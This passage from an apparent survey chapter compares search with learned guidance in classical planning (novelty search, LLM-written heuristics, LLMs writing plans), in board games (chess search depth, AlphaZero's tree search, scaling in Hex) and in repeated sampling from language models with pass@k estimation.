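Unlike a random choice, *width-based* search takes account of where the search has already been, by recording the facts that have appeared so far. In the van example, suppose the search has generated three states: the start, the van at the farm, and the van at the farm with the farm parcel unloaded. The van now drives back to the depot, where it started. Every fact in this state has appeared before, but the *pair* "van at the depot, farm parcel at the farm" has not. The state therefore has a novelty of 2, while a state with a new fact would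 have a novelty of 1. The search expands states with lower numbers first. Reloading the parcel at the farm would recreate an old state.

The landmark count stalled at the return to the depot. With a record of pairs, the search can favor that step without estimating distance.

In practice, planners combine this record with a little guidance. Best-first width search ranks states by novelty and breaks ties by the number of unmet goals. It compares each state only with earlier states that have the same number of unmet goals and the same value of a second progress counter. Each time the search meets a goal, it starts a fresh record, so facts it has already seen can count as new again.

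Records of this kind grow quickly. A task with 1,000 facts has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, so planners rarely go beyond pairs. Once a search has seen most of the pairs, nearly every state counts as equally unoriginal, and the record no longer helps choose between them. *Count-based Novelty Exploration in Classical Planning* (Rosa and Lipovetzky, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no record with counts. Its planner counts how many earlier states contained each fact and scores a state by the count of its rarest fact. In the van example, "van at the depot" and "farm parcel at the farm" have each appeared once and "mill parcel in the van" three times, so the score is 1. The search expands states with low scores first. Counts can still distinguish states after every fact has appeared, and the planner has to store only one number per fact.

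On 1,831 competition tasks, the pair record and the counts each solved 1,510 when used alone, but they did well in different domains. In the 2023 competition's Ricochet Robots domain, a version with counts solved 19 of 20 tasks and the equivalent version with pairs solved one, while pairs did better in various other domains. Rosa and Lipovetzky then capped the queue at 524,287 states. Once the queue is full, a new state is added only if it ranks better than a state chosen at random from the bottom of the queue. The cap raised the totals to 1,555 for pairs and 1,568 for counts, mainly because the searches took longer to run out of memory. The gain therefore resembles the effect of a larger budget more than that of a better kind of exploration. Alternating between the two measures brought the total to 1,600.

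The first stage of LAMA solved 1,535 of these tasks. This comparison is between whole planners, so it isolates exploration less cleanly than the triangle-search experiment. The novelty planner's lead is still striking, because its main criterion ignores the goal, while LAMA's search is built around two estimates of distance. The novelty planner solved 15 of 20 tasks in Labyrinth, where LAMA solved one, but only 5 of 20 in Rubik's Cube, where LAMA solved all of them. A combined planner that tried novelty first and switched to LAMA when it ran short of memory or time solved 1,662 tasks overall.

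Tomasz and Valenzano (2025), in *Augmenting Exploration with Locally Greedy Probes*, looked at problems on which greedy search struggles and exploration helps. They found that these problems often contain many states from which plain greedy search would quickly reach the goal. Greedy search can never get to many of those states from the start state, but exploration can, so it helps even when the heuristic is decent. They therefore paused exploration whenever it found a state with a better estimate than its parent's, and followed the heuristic along a single path for as long as the estimate kept improving. This made several exploration methods more effective.

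In *Understanding and Improving Local Exploration for GBFS*, Xie, Müller and Holte (2015) had earlier traced the benefit to tasks that mix small and large uninformative regions. Launching small local searches from inside these regions made planning more than a thousand times faster in three tasks they analysed in detail, but three tasks are too few to establish a typical gain.

On this account, exploration makes an existing heuristic more useful rather than replacing it. Exploration should therefore help less with a better heuristic that has fewer plateaus.

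### The same search with a new heuristic

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, ran the opposite experiment by keeping greedy search and having a language model write the heuristic. The model received the PDDL description of a domain, two example tasks and some sample code, and wrote a Python function to estimate the number of actions remaining. They asked for 25 functions per domain, ran each on a set of training tasks, and kept the one that solved the most. Then they tested it on 90 new tasks in each of eight domains, many of them far larger than the training tasks. For example, the largest Blocksworld training task had 29 blocks, and the largest test task had 488.

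| Heuristic in greedy search | Planner written in | Tasks solved (of 720) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Python | 120 |
| FF | Python | 243 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |
| FF | C++ | 295 |
| Additive (best of six standard heuristics) | C++ | 324 |
| Learned from training tasks | C++ | 371 |

Only the heuristic changed between the 243 and 373 results, so that comparison best shows its effect. The C++ planners run much faster and so examine many more states in the 30 minutes allowed, but with FF this added only 52 tasks. The learned heuristic in the last row uses a statistical method to predict distance from patterns in the relations between a task's objects (Weisfeiler-Leman features). It matched R1's total, but ran on the faster planner.

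In the Spanner domain, R1's heuristic accounted for a constraint that FF's ignores. A worker walks down a one-way corridor, picking up spanners to tighten nuts at the far end, and each spanner works only once. In FF's simplified task, a used spanner remains usable, so one is enough for every nut. R1's function assigned each nut its own spanner and added a large penalty if there were too few. It solved 70 tasks, against 30 for FF. FF did better in Floortile, where robots paint a floor and can trap themselves, solving 10 tasks against 4 for R1's function.

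A heuristic that solves more tasks doesn't always give better guidance. In Rovers, the search reached the goal in fewer expansions with FF, but R1's function solved more tasks (32 against 28) because it was faster to compute. *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning* (2025), a very large study of settings for learned heuristics, likewise found that the best settings tended to use small, fast models rather than more expressive ones. It also found no strong correlation between various training measures and planning performance, so accuracy on training data is a poor guide to how much search a heuristic will save.

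Choosing the best of 25 functions is also a search, with the training tasks as the verifier. Corrêa and colleagues tried different numbers of candidates with another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Going from one candidate to five helped most, and further candidates helped less, though two domains were still improving between 20 and 25. Because they ran this test on the training tasks and not with R1, it doesn't show how many of R1's 130 extra tasks depended on having several candidates. All 200 of R1's functions cost about six dollars, and the chosen ones can be reused for every later task in their domains.

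In the workshop paper *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) ran a much larger search over heuristics, looking for a single function that would work in any domain. A group of language models repeatedly rewrote C++ heuristics, and an archive kept the best at each combination of accuracy and speed. After 320 rounds per run, the best evolved heuristic solved 368 of 720 test tasks in greedy search, while the best of 19 hand-made heuristics solved 352. The 16-task lead probably overstates the method's advantage somewhat, because they chose which heuristics to highlight partly by their test results, from 18 main runs and one earlier one.

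Their comparison of starting points may be more informative. Nine runs began with FF and nine with a "blind" heuristic that contains almost no information. Three of the blind runs finished with better training scores than every FF run, although blind runs also varied more. The best heuristic overall came from a blind run and ended up as an elaborated version of FF. The best heuristic from the FF runs returned the same values as FF but ran faster, and it solved 352 tasks to FF's 350. Gestrin and Seipp conclude that diversity mattered more than a strong start. The evidence is thin, with only nine runs of each kind, but it fits the pattern on plateaus, where a greedy search from a good position can stay close to it.

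Language models can also write heuristics for finding optimal plans. *LeanPlan* (2026) pairs each generated heuristic with a machine-checkable proof that it never overestimates. In A∗ search it solved the most tasks from the 2023 competition's learning track. Its largest gain came in Spanner, where its heuristic recognises dead ends, but without Spanner it still solved 209 tasks, compared with 191 for SCP, a strong standard method. SCP did better in four domains. Of the 595 tasks with more objects than any in training, *LeanPlan* solved 53 and SCP 13. Better heuristics alone may not be enough to solve the rest, because A∗ may need an enormous search even with nearly perfect estimates.

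All of these satisficing results come from greedy search with no extras, which is the right setting for isolating a heuristic, but stronger planners are available. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) reports that full LAMA solved 557 of the 900 test tasks in the competition's ten domains. LAMA's domain-by-domain results in another paper add up to about 400 of the 720 tasks that Corrêa and colleagues used. The machines and settings differ, so a gap of 30 tasks either way means little. Still, the new heuristics in a plain search had roughly caught up with, but not clearly passed, LAMA, an old planner that combines ordinary heuristics with a better-organised search.

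### When search makes a learned heuristic worse

In the other paper, *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained a neural network to score the available actions in a state. During training, the network guided searches on practice tasks, and the results of each search were used to improve the network before the next. They then tested the same network in two ways. In the first, the planner always took the top-scored action and never went back. In the second, the scores guided weighted A∗, a version of A∗ that gives the heuristic extra weight, with up to 10,000 expansions or an hour per task.

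| Domain | Network alone | Network with search | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% | 61% |
| Spanner | 100% | 27% | 33% |
| Transport | 73% | 57% | 77% |
| Satellite | 61% | 33% | 100% |
| Floortile | 20% | 28% | 13% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% | 44% |

Averaged over all ten domains, the network solved 62% of tasks alone but 47% with search, even though the search had the same knowledge and more chances to recover from mistakes. Aichmüller and colleagues give two reasons. Some test tasks have so many available actions that expanding even a few states takes too long. The hardest Childsnack task, which involves making and serving sandwiches, starts with 46.7 million. Also, on large, unfamiliar tasks, the network was better at ranking the actions in one state than at comparing states in different parts of the search. Taking the top action requires only ranking actions, while A∗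 must also compare thousands of distant states to choose which to expand next.

Search did help when the tasks were no larger than those in training. On 1,000 small Sokoban levels, the network solved 681 alone and all 1,000 with search, which took an average of 207 expansions, compared with 3,298 for an earlier learned heuristic in the same kind of search. Irreversible mistakes in Sokoban are easy to make and hard to foresee, so a planner gains a lot from being able to go back. Even with the same heuristic, then, whether to search more depends on the domain and on how reliable the heuristic's scores remain.

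One response is to change the search to suit learned heuristics. Wang and Trevizan (2025), in *Leveraging Action Relational Structures for Integrated Learning and Planning*, divide each action into smaller choices. In the sandwich domain, the planner first chooses between making and serving, then which sandwich, then which child. If an action has three slots with 100 candidates each, ordinary search may score up to a million complete actions, while their planner can fill one slot at a time and score about 300 options. This leaves time for a slower and more accurate heuristic. Their planner solved more tasks than the leading learned heuristic on the 2023 tasks. It also solved more than LAMA when they added a set of tasks with very many actions, though that result depends partly on which tasks they chose to add.

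Another learned system, Distincter, also changes the search. It uses a network to estimate distance and to discard states that are equivalent to ones already seen. In its published results, it solved an average of about 65% of problems over the ten domains, slightly more than LAMA's 62%. In Childsnack it solved 71%, compared with LAMA's 40%. Aichmüller and colleagues suggest that removing equivalent states partly makes up for the enormous number of actions in that domain. LAMA is far ahead in Rovers and Satellite, because the networks can't represent some of the relationships that matter there. Neither more search nor more training of the same network would supply the missing information without much more computation.

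### Language models that write the plan themselves

Until recently, language models were useful in planning only for writing heuristics or PDDL. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models for complete plans. They generated 360 new tasks in the same eight domains, gave each model one attempt at each task without tools, and checked every plan with a separate program. They then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string, which makes no difference to a planner. They later extended the paper to models from 2026.

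| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won the satisficing track of the 2023 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it overall, including in Spanner (45 of 45 tasks against 30) and Childsnack (44 against 23), but lost in Rovers (16 against 31). Corrêa and colleagues note that the models did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers, a method that works on any task in the domain and needs no search. Gemini recognised four of the eight domains from their structure despite the random strings. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks than without the strings, so recognising familiar domains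 can't explain most of its success.

On easier benchmarks, the best models now score about as well planning on their own as they do with a planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models both planning directly and translating tasks into PDDL for a planner. On PlanBench, whose Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% either way. GPT-5-mini rose from 77% to 92% with the planner, and GPT-5.4 also improved substantially.

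These results provide little evidence about whether the models gained better judgement or learned to consider more options. The classical planners ran on one processor core with 8 GB of memory, often for only seconds, whereas the models needed clusters of specialised chips and far more energy. Each model had one attempt, but it could write a long chain of reasoning before it answered. When random strings replaced the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and solved slightly fewer tasks. Some of those tokens may describe plans that the model considered and rejected. Nobody counted those plans, so the models can't be compared at a fixed number of expansions, as planners can.

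## Board games: evaluation, depth and learned move selection

Researchers can measure exactly how many positions a chess program examines and how far ahead it looks, and they can run thousands of games between two versions to find out which is stronger. They have therefore used board games for decades to run experiments on search depth and evaluation.

### Every move or a few moves

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described two ways to search. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so there are about 1,000 continuations after one move by each side and about a billion after three. A program can't follow all of these to the end of the game, so it has to stop earlier and score the positions it reaches with an *evaluation function*, a value function for game positions. Shannon's example gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1.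 It subtracts half a point for certain pawn weaknesses and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program.

Under Shannon's *type A* strategy, the program examines every variation to a fixed depth. Shannon expected such a program to be slow and to play weakly. Even if it evaluated each position in a millionth of a second, looking three moves ahead for each side would take more than 16 minutes. Stopping at a fixed depth also causes serious misjudgements. If the search ends just after White has captured a queen, the evaluation shows White far ahead, although Black is about to recapture.

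A *type B* program follows captures, checks and other forcing moves until the position is quiet, and explores only moves that pass a preliminary test. Shannon took the idea from human play. In an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master who thought aloud considered only 16 variations, containing 44 positions in all. Shannon also saw that a crude test would discard a move that seems to give a piece away, even though such a move may be very strong.

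The early selective programs had this weakness, but according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, type B remained the most popular approach until the 1970s.

The type A programs that displaced them relied on alpha-beta pruning, which reaches the same answer as a full search but skips moves that can't affect it. If the first move the program tries for White guarantees a score of at least +1, and it finds a reply to the second that leaves White at −7, it can ignore all other replies to the second move, because that move is already worse than the first. How much the program can skip depends on the order in which it tries moves. With 30 moves per position and a depth of six *plies* (a ply is one move by one side), a full search has 729 million final positions. Alpha-beta needs only about 54,000 of them if it always tries the best move first, and may need them all if it tries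 the worst first.

"Brute force" in chess succeeded partly because of guidance. A quick guess about which moves are good lets the program search much deeper in the same time. If the guess is wrong, the search takes longer, but the program can still find the good move.

### What another ply is worth

A chess player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score about 76% in a match, counting a draw as half a point. In 1982, Ken Thompson found that searching one ply deeper made a chess program more than 200 Elo points stronger. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) reports that a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent usually scores about 80%, which corresponds to a 240-point Elo advantage. Several experiments had found roughly this advantage at every depth tested. In Othello and checkers, however, each extra ply helped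 less than the one before.

Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, argued that chess was no exception. Search and knowledge can partly replace each other, and a program with perfect knowledge, or one that could search to the end of every game, would need only one of them. Junghanns and Schaeffer tested their account of this trade-off in chess, Othello and checkers with a new measure, the "noisy oracle", a source of correct answers to which noise adds some errors. They concluded that the steady gains reported for chess were misleading and came from properties of chess and chess programs rather than from the trade-off itself.

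One such property, according to their companion paper, is that chess programs searching up to 9 plies deep made so many errors that the diminishing returns didn't show up in match results. To see how this can happen, suppose errors occur at random, an extra ply removes a quarter of them, and the side with fewer errors wins. If the shallower program averages eight errors a game and the deeper one six, the deeper one scores about 70%. If they average 0.4 and 0.3, both sides make the same number of errors in most games, and the deeper program scores only about 54%. The extra ply still removes a quarter of the errors, but it helps much less when errors are rare.

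Showing the effect directly took many more games. In 2000, Heinz had Fritz 6, one of the strongest programs of the day, play 17,150 games against itself. In most of the matches, one side searched a ply deeper than the other, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. The advantage of the extra ply shrank as depth increased, with 95% statistical confidence. Earlier matches had often been too short to support their conclusions. In the forum post *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, Fierz (2003) calculated that the 40-game matches behind a similar claim for the checkers program Chinook had margins of error of 5 or 6 percentage points, though he thought the claim was probably correct.

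Other researchers gave programs a set of positions and recorded how often the preferred move changed when the search went a ply deeper. In 2005, Steenhuisen searched with the program Crafty to depths of 18 to 20 plies and found that new best moves became steadily rarer. Guid and Bratko (2007), in *Factors Affecting Diminishing Returns for Searching Deeper*, compared Crafty with Rybka, which was rated more than 250 points higher, on over 40,000 positions from world championship matches. The table shows how often the preferred move changed, with positions grouped by each program's own 12-ply evaluation in pawns.

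| Increase in depth | Crafty, 0 to 1 pawn ahead | Rybka, 0 to 1 pawn ahead | Crafty, 2 or more ahead | Rybka, 2 or more ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 plies | 36.0% | 28.6% | 37.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 to 7 plies | 30.5% | 24.0% | 26.2% | 16.3% |
| 11 to 12 plies | 23.2% | 19.0% | 17.9% | 12.2% |

Rybka's choice of move changed less often at every depth. Guid and Bratko attribute this to its better evaluation function, which is plausible, since deeper search is less likely to change the choice of a program that already ranks the right move first. In a journal version, they added a third program, Shredder, and also found that the returns from deeper search depended on the quality of the evaluation.

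The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Crafty and Rybka differed in how they searched as well as in how they evaluated, so a twelve-ply search may not have involved the same amount of work in both. A change of move is also not necessarily an improvement, since a program could alternate between two good moves. Monty Newborn had hypothesized that the strength added by each extra ply is proportional to how often that ply changes the program's move. In the closer positions, the rate of change fell between the shallowest and deepest steps by 36% for Crafty and 34% for Rybka. If Newborn's hypothesis holds, the value of an extra ply fell by about the same proportion in both programs.

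### A search that learns where to look

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing itself, returned to something like Shannon's type B strategy. A single neural network provides both the policy and the value function that guide its *Monte Carlo tree search*, which adds positions to its tree one at a time.

Each addition to the tree is called a simulation. The program starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't examined before. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move on the path, reversing it for the opponent's moves. At each step on the way down, it follows the move with the highest total of

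Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the position. The constant c controls how much the search explores. After the last simulation, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

Here is one such choice after 100 visits, with c set to 1 and results running from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win:

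| Move | Policy | Times tried | Average result | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 69 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| B | 20% | 24 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| C | 10% | 6 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

The policy strongly favoured A, so most simulations went to A. B has done better so far, and the next simulation goes to B. If B keeps doing better, it will eventually have more visits than A, and the program will play B even though its policy had ranked it second.

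Unlike a type B program with a strict test, this search never permanently rules a move out, but it may take a very long time to try one. If the search scores an untried move at 0.50 and the best alternative has settled at 0.60, the untried move needs a bonus of more than 0.10 to be selected. With a policy probability of 1%, it gets its first simulation after about 100 visits, and with 0.1%, after about 10,000. Under this formula, if the policy underestimates a move's probability by a factor of ten, the search needs about a hundred times as many visits before it tries the move.

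The search also supplies the training data. A policy combined with a tree search plays better than the policy alone. AlphaZero therefore uses the search to play games against itself, and trains the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. The next search then starts from a better policy.

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) matched AlphaZero against Stockfish, then the strongest conventional chess engine. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6, while examining about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. This is good evidence that AlphaZero was better at choosing which positions to examine, at judging them, or both. It is much weaker evidence about which program needed less computation, because each network evaluation takes far more arithmetic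 than a hand-written one, and AlphaZero ran on specialised chips while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors.

The network was far weaker without the search. For AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go, DeepMind published ratings of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for the network alone, playing its first-choice move. The network alone was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

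*Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026), a paper posted on a chess programming forum, shows how such a gain builds up. Alsakka took a small chess network with 3.45 million parameters and varied only the number of simulations per move.

| Simulations per move | Rating on Alsakka's scale |
|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 2,448 |
| 800 | 2,734 |
| 1,600 | 2,780 |
| 3,200 | 2,839 |
| 6,400 | 2,903 |
| 12,800 | 2,967 |

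Beyond 800 simulations, each doubling added about 55 to 60 rating points, with no sign of levelling off. Each rating has a margin of error of roughly 75 to 115 points, so single steps in the table mean little, but the rise over the whole table is too large to be noise. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed.

### Trading training for search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) varied both the network and the amount of search to measure how much search a better network can replace. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. He chose it because it is easy to program and its difficulty changes with board size.

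Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024. He saved 2,800 snapshots from the training runs and had them play each other, with 1,024 games per pairing and about 700 million in total. To set the top of the scale of playing strength, he also played the best agents against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and they were competitive with it. Every agent searched a tree of 64 positions per move, both in training and in these games.

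On each board, strength stayed near random play until training computation passed a threshold. It then rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in computation and levelled off at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. The curves were so regular that Jones could predict results on larger boards from those on smaller ones.

He then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied the search from 1 position per move to 512. More search made a given snapshot stronger, up to a limit. Among snapshots of equal strength, ten times as much training computation could replace about fifteen times as much computation during play. For example, a network that searches 10 positions per move can match one of the same size that searches 150 but had a tenth of the training. This trade-off ends at one position per move, because the search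 can't be reduced further.

Training takes far more computation than searching for a single move, so it isn't always the more efficient choice, even though the ratio favors it. Jones found that a network needing about 500,000 operations per evaluation was enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board. Cutting its search from 64 positions to about 4 saves some 30 million operations per move. Raising the training computation from 10^16 operations to 10^17, the most he allowed on that board, adds 9 × 10^16. On these rough figures, the savings in search would match the extra training computation after about three billion moves. A single tournament has far fewer moves than that, so searching more would take much less computation.

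Jones had expected search to need less compute than training, and he was surprised that the two traded off almost equally. He suggests that a search only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve choices across every position that might come up.

Training computation isn't a pure measure of guidance either, because most of it goes into self-play, in which the program searches before every move. Neumann and Gros (2022) used a similar setup in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* and counted about 2,000 network evaluations in self-play for every update to the network. So Jones measured a trade-off between search done during training, whose results the network stores, and search done when the trained program plays.

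Jones also noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time. The same thing happens in a game where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. In that game, the player with more computation has an advantage only because it draws more numbers. If Hex worked this way, better-trained agents might just have more strategies to choose from, and what looks like better guidance would be wider coverage. Jones didn't claim this, and he called the match serendipity unless other games showed the same pattern.

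### Other games, and larger networks that play worse

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five tokens and rotate a quarter of the board after each turn. In both games, doubling the training computation gave a win rate of about 59%, compared with about 71% when they applied the same formula to Jones's Hex data. A simple model in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation, and the highest number wins, predicts 67% for every game. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex differs, though both the games and the network designs were different.

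Their results for network size are a cleaner test of guidance, because every agent had the same number of simulations per move. When they trained each network until more training hardly helped, one with twice as many parameters as its opponent scored about 65%. The benefit of a larger network was almost identical in Connect Four, where a player has at most 7 possible moves, and Pentago, where there can be as many as 288, which is surprising if the network helps mainly by narrowing down the choices. A network's error on positions labelled by a game solver was a poor predictor of how playing strength would improve with size, much as training accuracy had been for planning heuristics.

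Larger networks don't always guide a search better. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) repeated the experiment on checkers and on Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits. With 300 simulations per move for every agent, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware agents with different training settings became stronger, so the original agents hadn't reached perfect play.

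They explain this by how often different positions appear in training. Connect Four games branch out and rarely end in the same position, while games of checkers and Oware tend to converge on a small set of endings, so a few late positions appear very often. The larger networks became more accurate on those positions and less accurate on the early ones, where more of the game is still undecided. The evidence is a correlation across four games, so some other feature of checkers and Oware could be responsible.

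Alsakka found that networks 1.4 to 2 times larger were not measurably stronger than the original, while eight times as much training data added about 90 points. Two doublings of the search would have added slightly more. This looks very different from the trade-off between training and search in Hex, but Alsakka trained his networks to copy Stockfish's evaluations and was already using nearly all of a database of 394 million positions. He had therefore already made the easy gains from training, which many of the Hex agents had not.

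He also tested whether the shape of the search matters at a fixed budget. One version looked briefly at every move, kept the most promising, searched those more deeply, and repeated the process. In his first tests it seemed as strong as the ordinary search and ran 4.8 times as fast. But when the two played each other over thousands of games, it was about 200 points weaker with the same number of simulations and roughly equal with the same time. The first tests were too noisy to detect a 200-point difference, which is a reason to distrust many claims of small gains in search efficiency.

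### Strong play from a single look

Enough training might remove the need for search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict how good each move is. Stockfish produced about 15 billion training examples by scoring the legal moves in each position from 10 million human games. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, scored every legal move in the current position and played the highest-scoring one without looking at any replies.

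It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was considerably lower. Fast games also suit a player that judges well at a glance, because human opponents have little time to calculate. And Stockfish had searched to produce each training score, so this network too stores the results of earlier search. (Researchers have found signs that some chess networks look ahead internally, which a later section takes up.)

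The choice of training positions also matters. Neumann and Gros recount an experiment by the same DeepMind researchers in which the network solved more chess puzzles when every distinct position appeared equally often in training than when positions appeared as often as they do in human games.

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), also at DeepMind, added search back to a similar network in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They trained a language model on several board games to predict the position after a move and evaluate it. For external planning, a separate program ran a Monte Carlo tree search, using the model to suggest moves, predict the resulting positions and evaluate them without a game engine. For internal planning, they trained the model to write out a small search tree as text and then state its chosen move.

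Both methods made the model substantially stronger than it was on its own. With external planning, it played chess at grandmaster level while examining far fewer positions than a conventional engine, closer to the number a human grandmaster considers. The improvement from external planning came from the search, because the underlying model was the same with and without it. The gain from internal planning is harder to attribute, because the extra training that taught the model to write out a search tree could also have improved its judgement.

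### A team that plays differently

While all of these experiments changed the guidance or the budget, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, increased the variety of candidate plans. They trained a single AlphaZero-style network to act as a team of players, and rewarded the players for differing from each other as well as for winning. The players came to prefer different openings and to place their pieces differently.

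The diverse team solved twice as many of the hardest puzzles as AlphaZero. These puzzles included Penrose positions, artificial arrangements that people can often judge at once but engines misjudge. The team also did better than one whose members were more alike, so the gain didn't come only from the number of players.

Under a group total, as with pass@k, a puzzle counts as solved if any member solves it. In a real game, the team has to choose one member's move. Zahavy and colleagues found that different members were best in different openings, and choosing a player for each opening made the team about 50 Elo stronger than AlphaZero. This gain is modest next to the doubled score on puzzles. In ordinary chess positions, a strong player's first choice is usually good enough, so an unusual alternative seldom changes the result. Alternatives helped much more on the hard puzzles, where AlphaZero's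 usual way of playing had failed.

Training several networks separately doesn't guarantee useful variety. Alsakka had a committee of independently trained chess networks vote on moves. The committee's move matched Stockfish's choice 94% of the time when all the networks agreed, compared with 37% when they all disagreed. Agreement was a good sign that a move was right, but the majority vote never played better than the best single network, because the networks tended to make the same mistakes. Unlike Zahavy and colleagues, Alsakka didn't reward the networks for being different, and a vote tends to reject a good move that only one network finds.

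### What changed in today's engines

Stockfish remains among the strongest engines, and its version 18 was the opponent in Alsakka's tests. It adopted a learned evaluation in 2020, two years after the match with AlphaZero was published, when Stockfish 12 added a small neural network of a type first developed for shogi. Most of the network's inputs stay the same after a move, so the program can update its calculation instead of starting again, and the network runs quickly on an ordinary processor. Even so, the engine examined fewer positions per second than it had with its hand-written evaluation. Its developers reported that the new version would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games against Stockfish 11 as it lost. By 2024 they had removed the hand-written evaluation.

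The search is still a form of alpha-beta, but it is far more selective than Shannon's type A. It searches moves that its ordering ranks low to a shallower depth, then searches them again more deeply if the first result is better than expected. The Chessprogramming wiki places most modern programs closer to type A, with some features of type B. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, still uses Monte Carlo tree search. Its largest changes have been to the network, where transformers replaced the original design.

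Stockfish's developers test proposed changes one at a time over many thousands of games, so they know roughly how much each one helps when they adopt it. But releases combine changes to the evaluation with changes to the search, and the two affect each other. A more reliable evaluation makes it safer to skip moves, so some of the engine's added depth comes from better evaluation. The evaluation also depends on search, because Stockfish's network learned from positions that other searches had scored, including some by Leela.

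## Drawing many solutions from a language model

With a language model, it is easy to raise the search budget without changing anything else. In *repeated sampling*, the user asks the same question many times and checks every answer. The answers differ because the model chooses each token at random, according to its own probabilities. Each answer is a complete candidate plan, drawn independently with the model as the policy.

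Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much repeated attempts improve a model's results. One of their benchmarks was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults reported on GitHub. The model has to edit a project's code so that its unit tests pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts, it produced at least one working fix for 56%. The model and the software around it stayed the same, so the whole gain came from the extra attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined two stronger models, fixed 43%.

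Weak models gained the most in proportion. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems with 10,000 samples. Pythia-160M, which is even smaller, went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems. The second result probably overstates the model's ability, because only the final answer is scored and a model can guess correctly by luck in 10,000 attempts. On the programming problems, where guessing is much harder, every Pythia model scored zero even after 10,000 samples.

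### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to draw five answers to each problem and see whether any is correct, but the result depends heavily on which five turn up. Brown and colleagues instead draw a larger number of answers, N, and count the correct ones, C. They then work out the chance that k answers picked at random from the N would include a correct one:

1 − (N−C choose k) / (N choose k)

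Pass@k is the average, over all problems, of the estimated chance that a set of k answers contains a correct one. For example, if one of ten answers to a problem is correct, half of all possible sets of five contain it, so the estimate for that problem is 50%.

Treating 1 in 10 as the model's true success probability p and calculating 1 − (1−p)^5 gives 41%. This method underestimates the success rate on average, because overstating p raises the result by less than understating p by the same amount lowers it. The first formula has no such bias, but it works only when k is no larger than N. Estimating the success rate for a million samples without drawing them therefore requires extrapolating from results at smaller k.

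### A few hard problems set the pace

Brown and colleagues found that many of their results roughly follow

log c ≈ a·k^b

where c is pass@k, k is the number of samples, and a and b are negative constants fitted to each model and task. They describe the fit as less exact than the scaling laws for training, and it is poor in some cases, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct writing formal proofs.

The curve rises much more slowly than the formula for a single problem would suggest. If DeepSeek's model had a 15.9% chance of fixing every SWE-bench fault, 27 samples would fix 99% of them. But 250 samples left 44% unfixed. The faults must differ widely in difficulty, and most of the unfixed ones must have a very low chance of success per sample.

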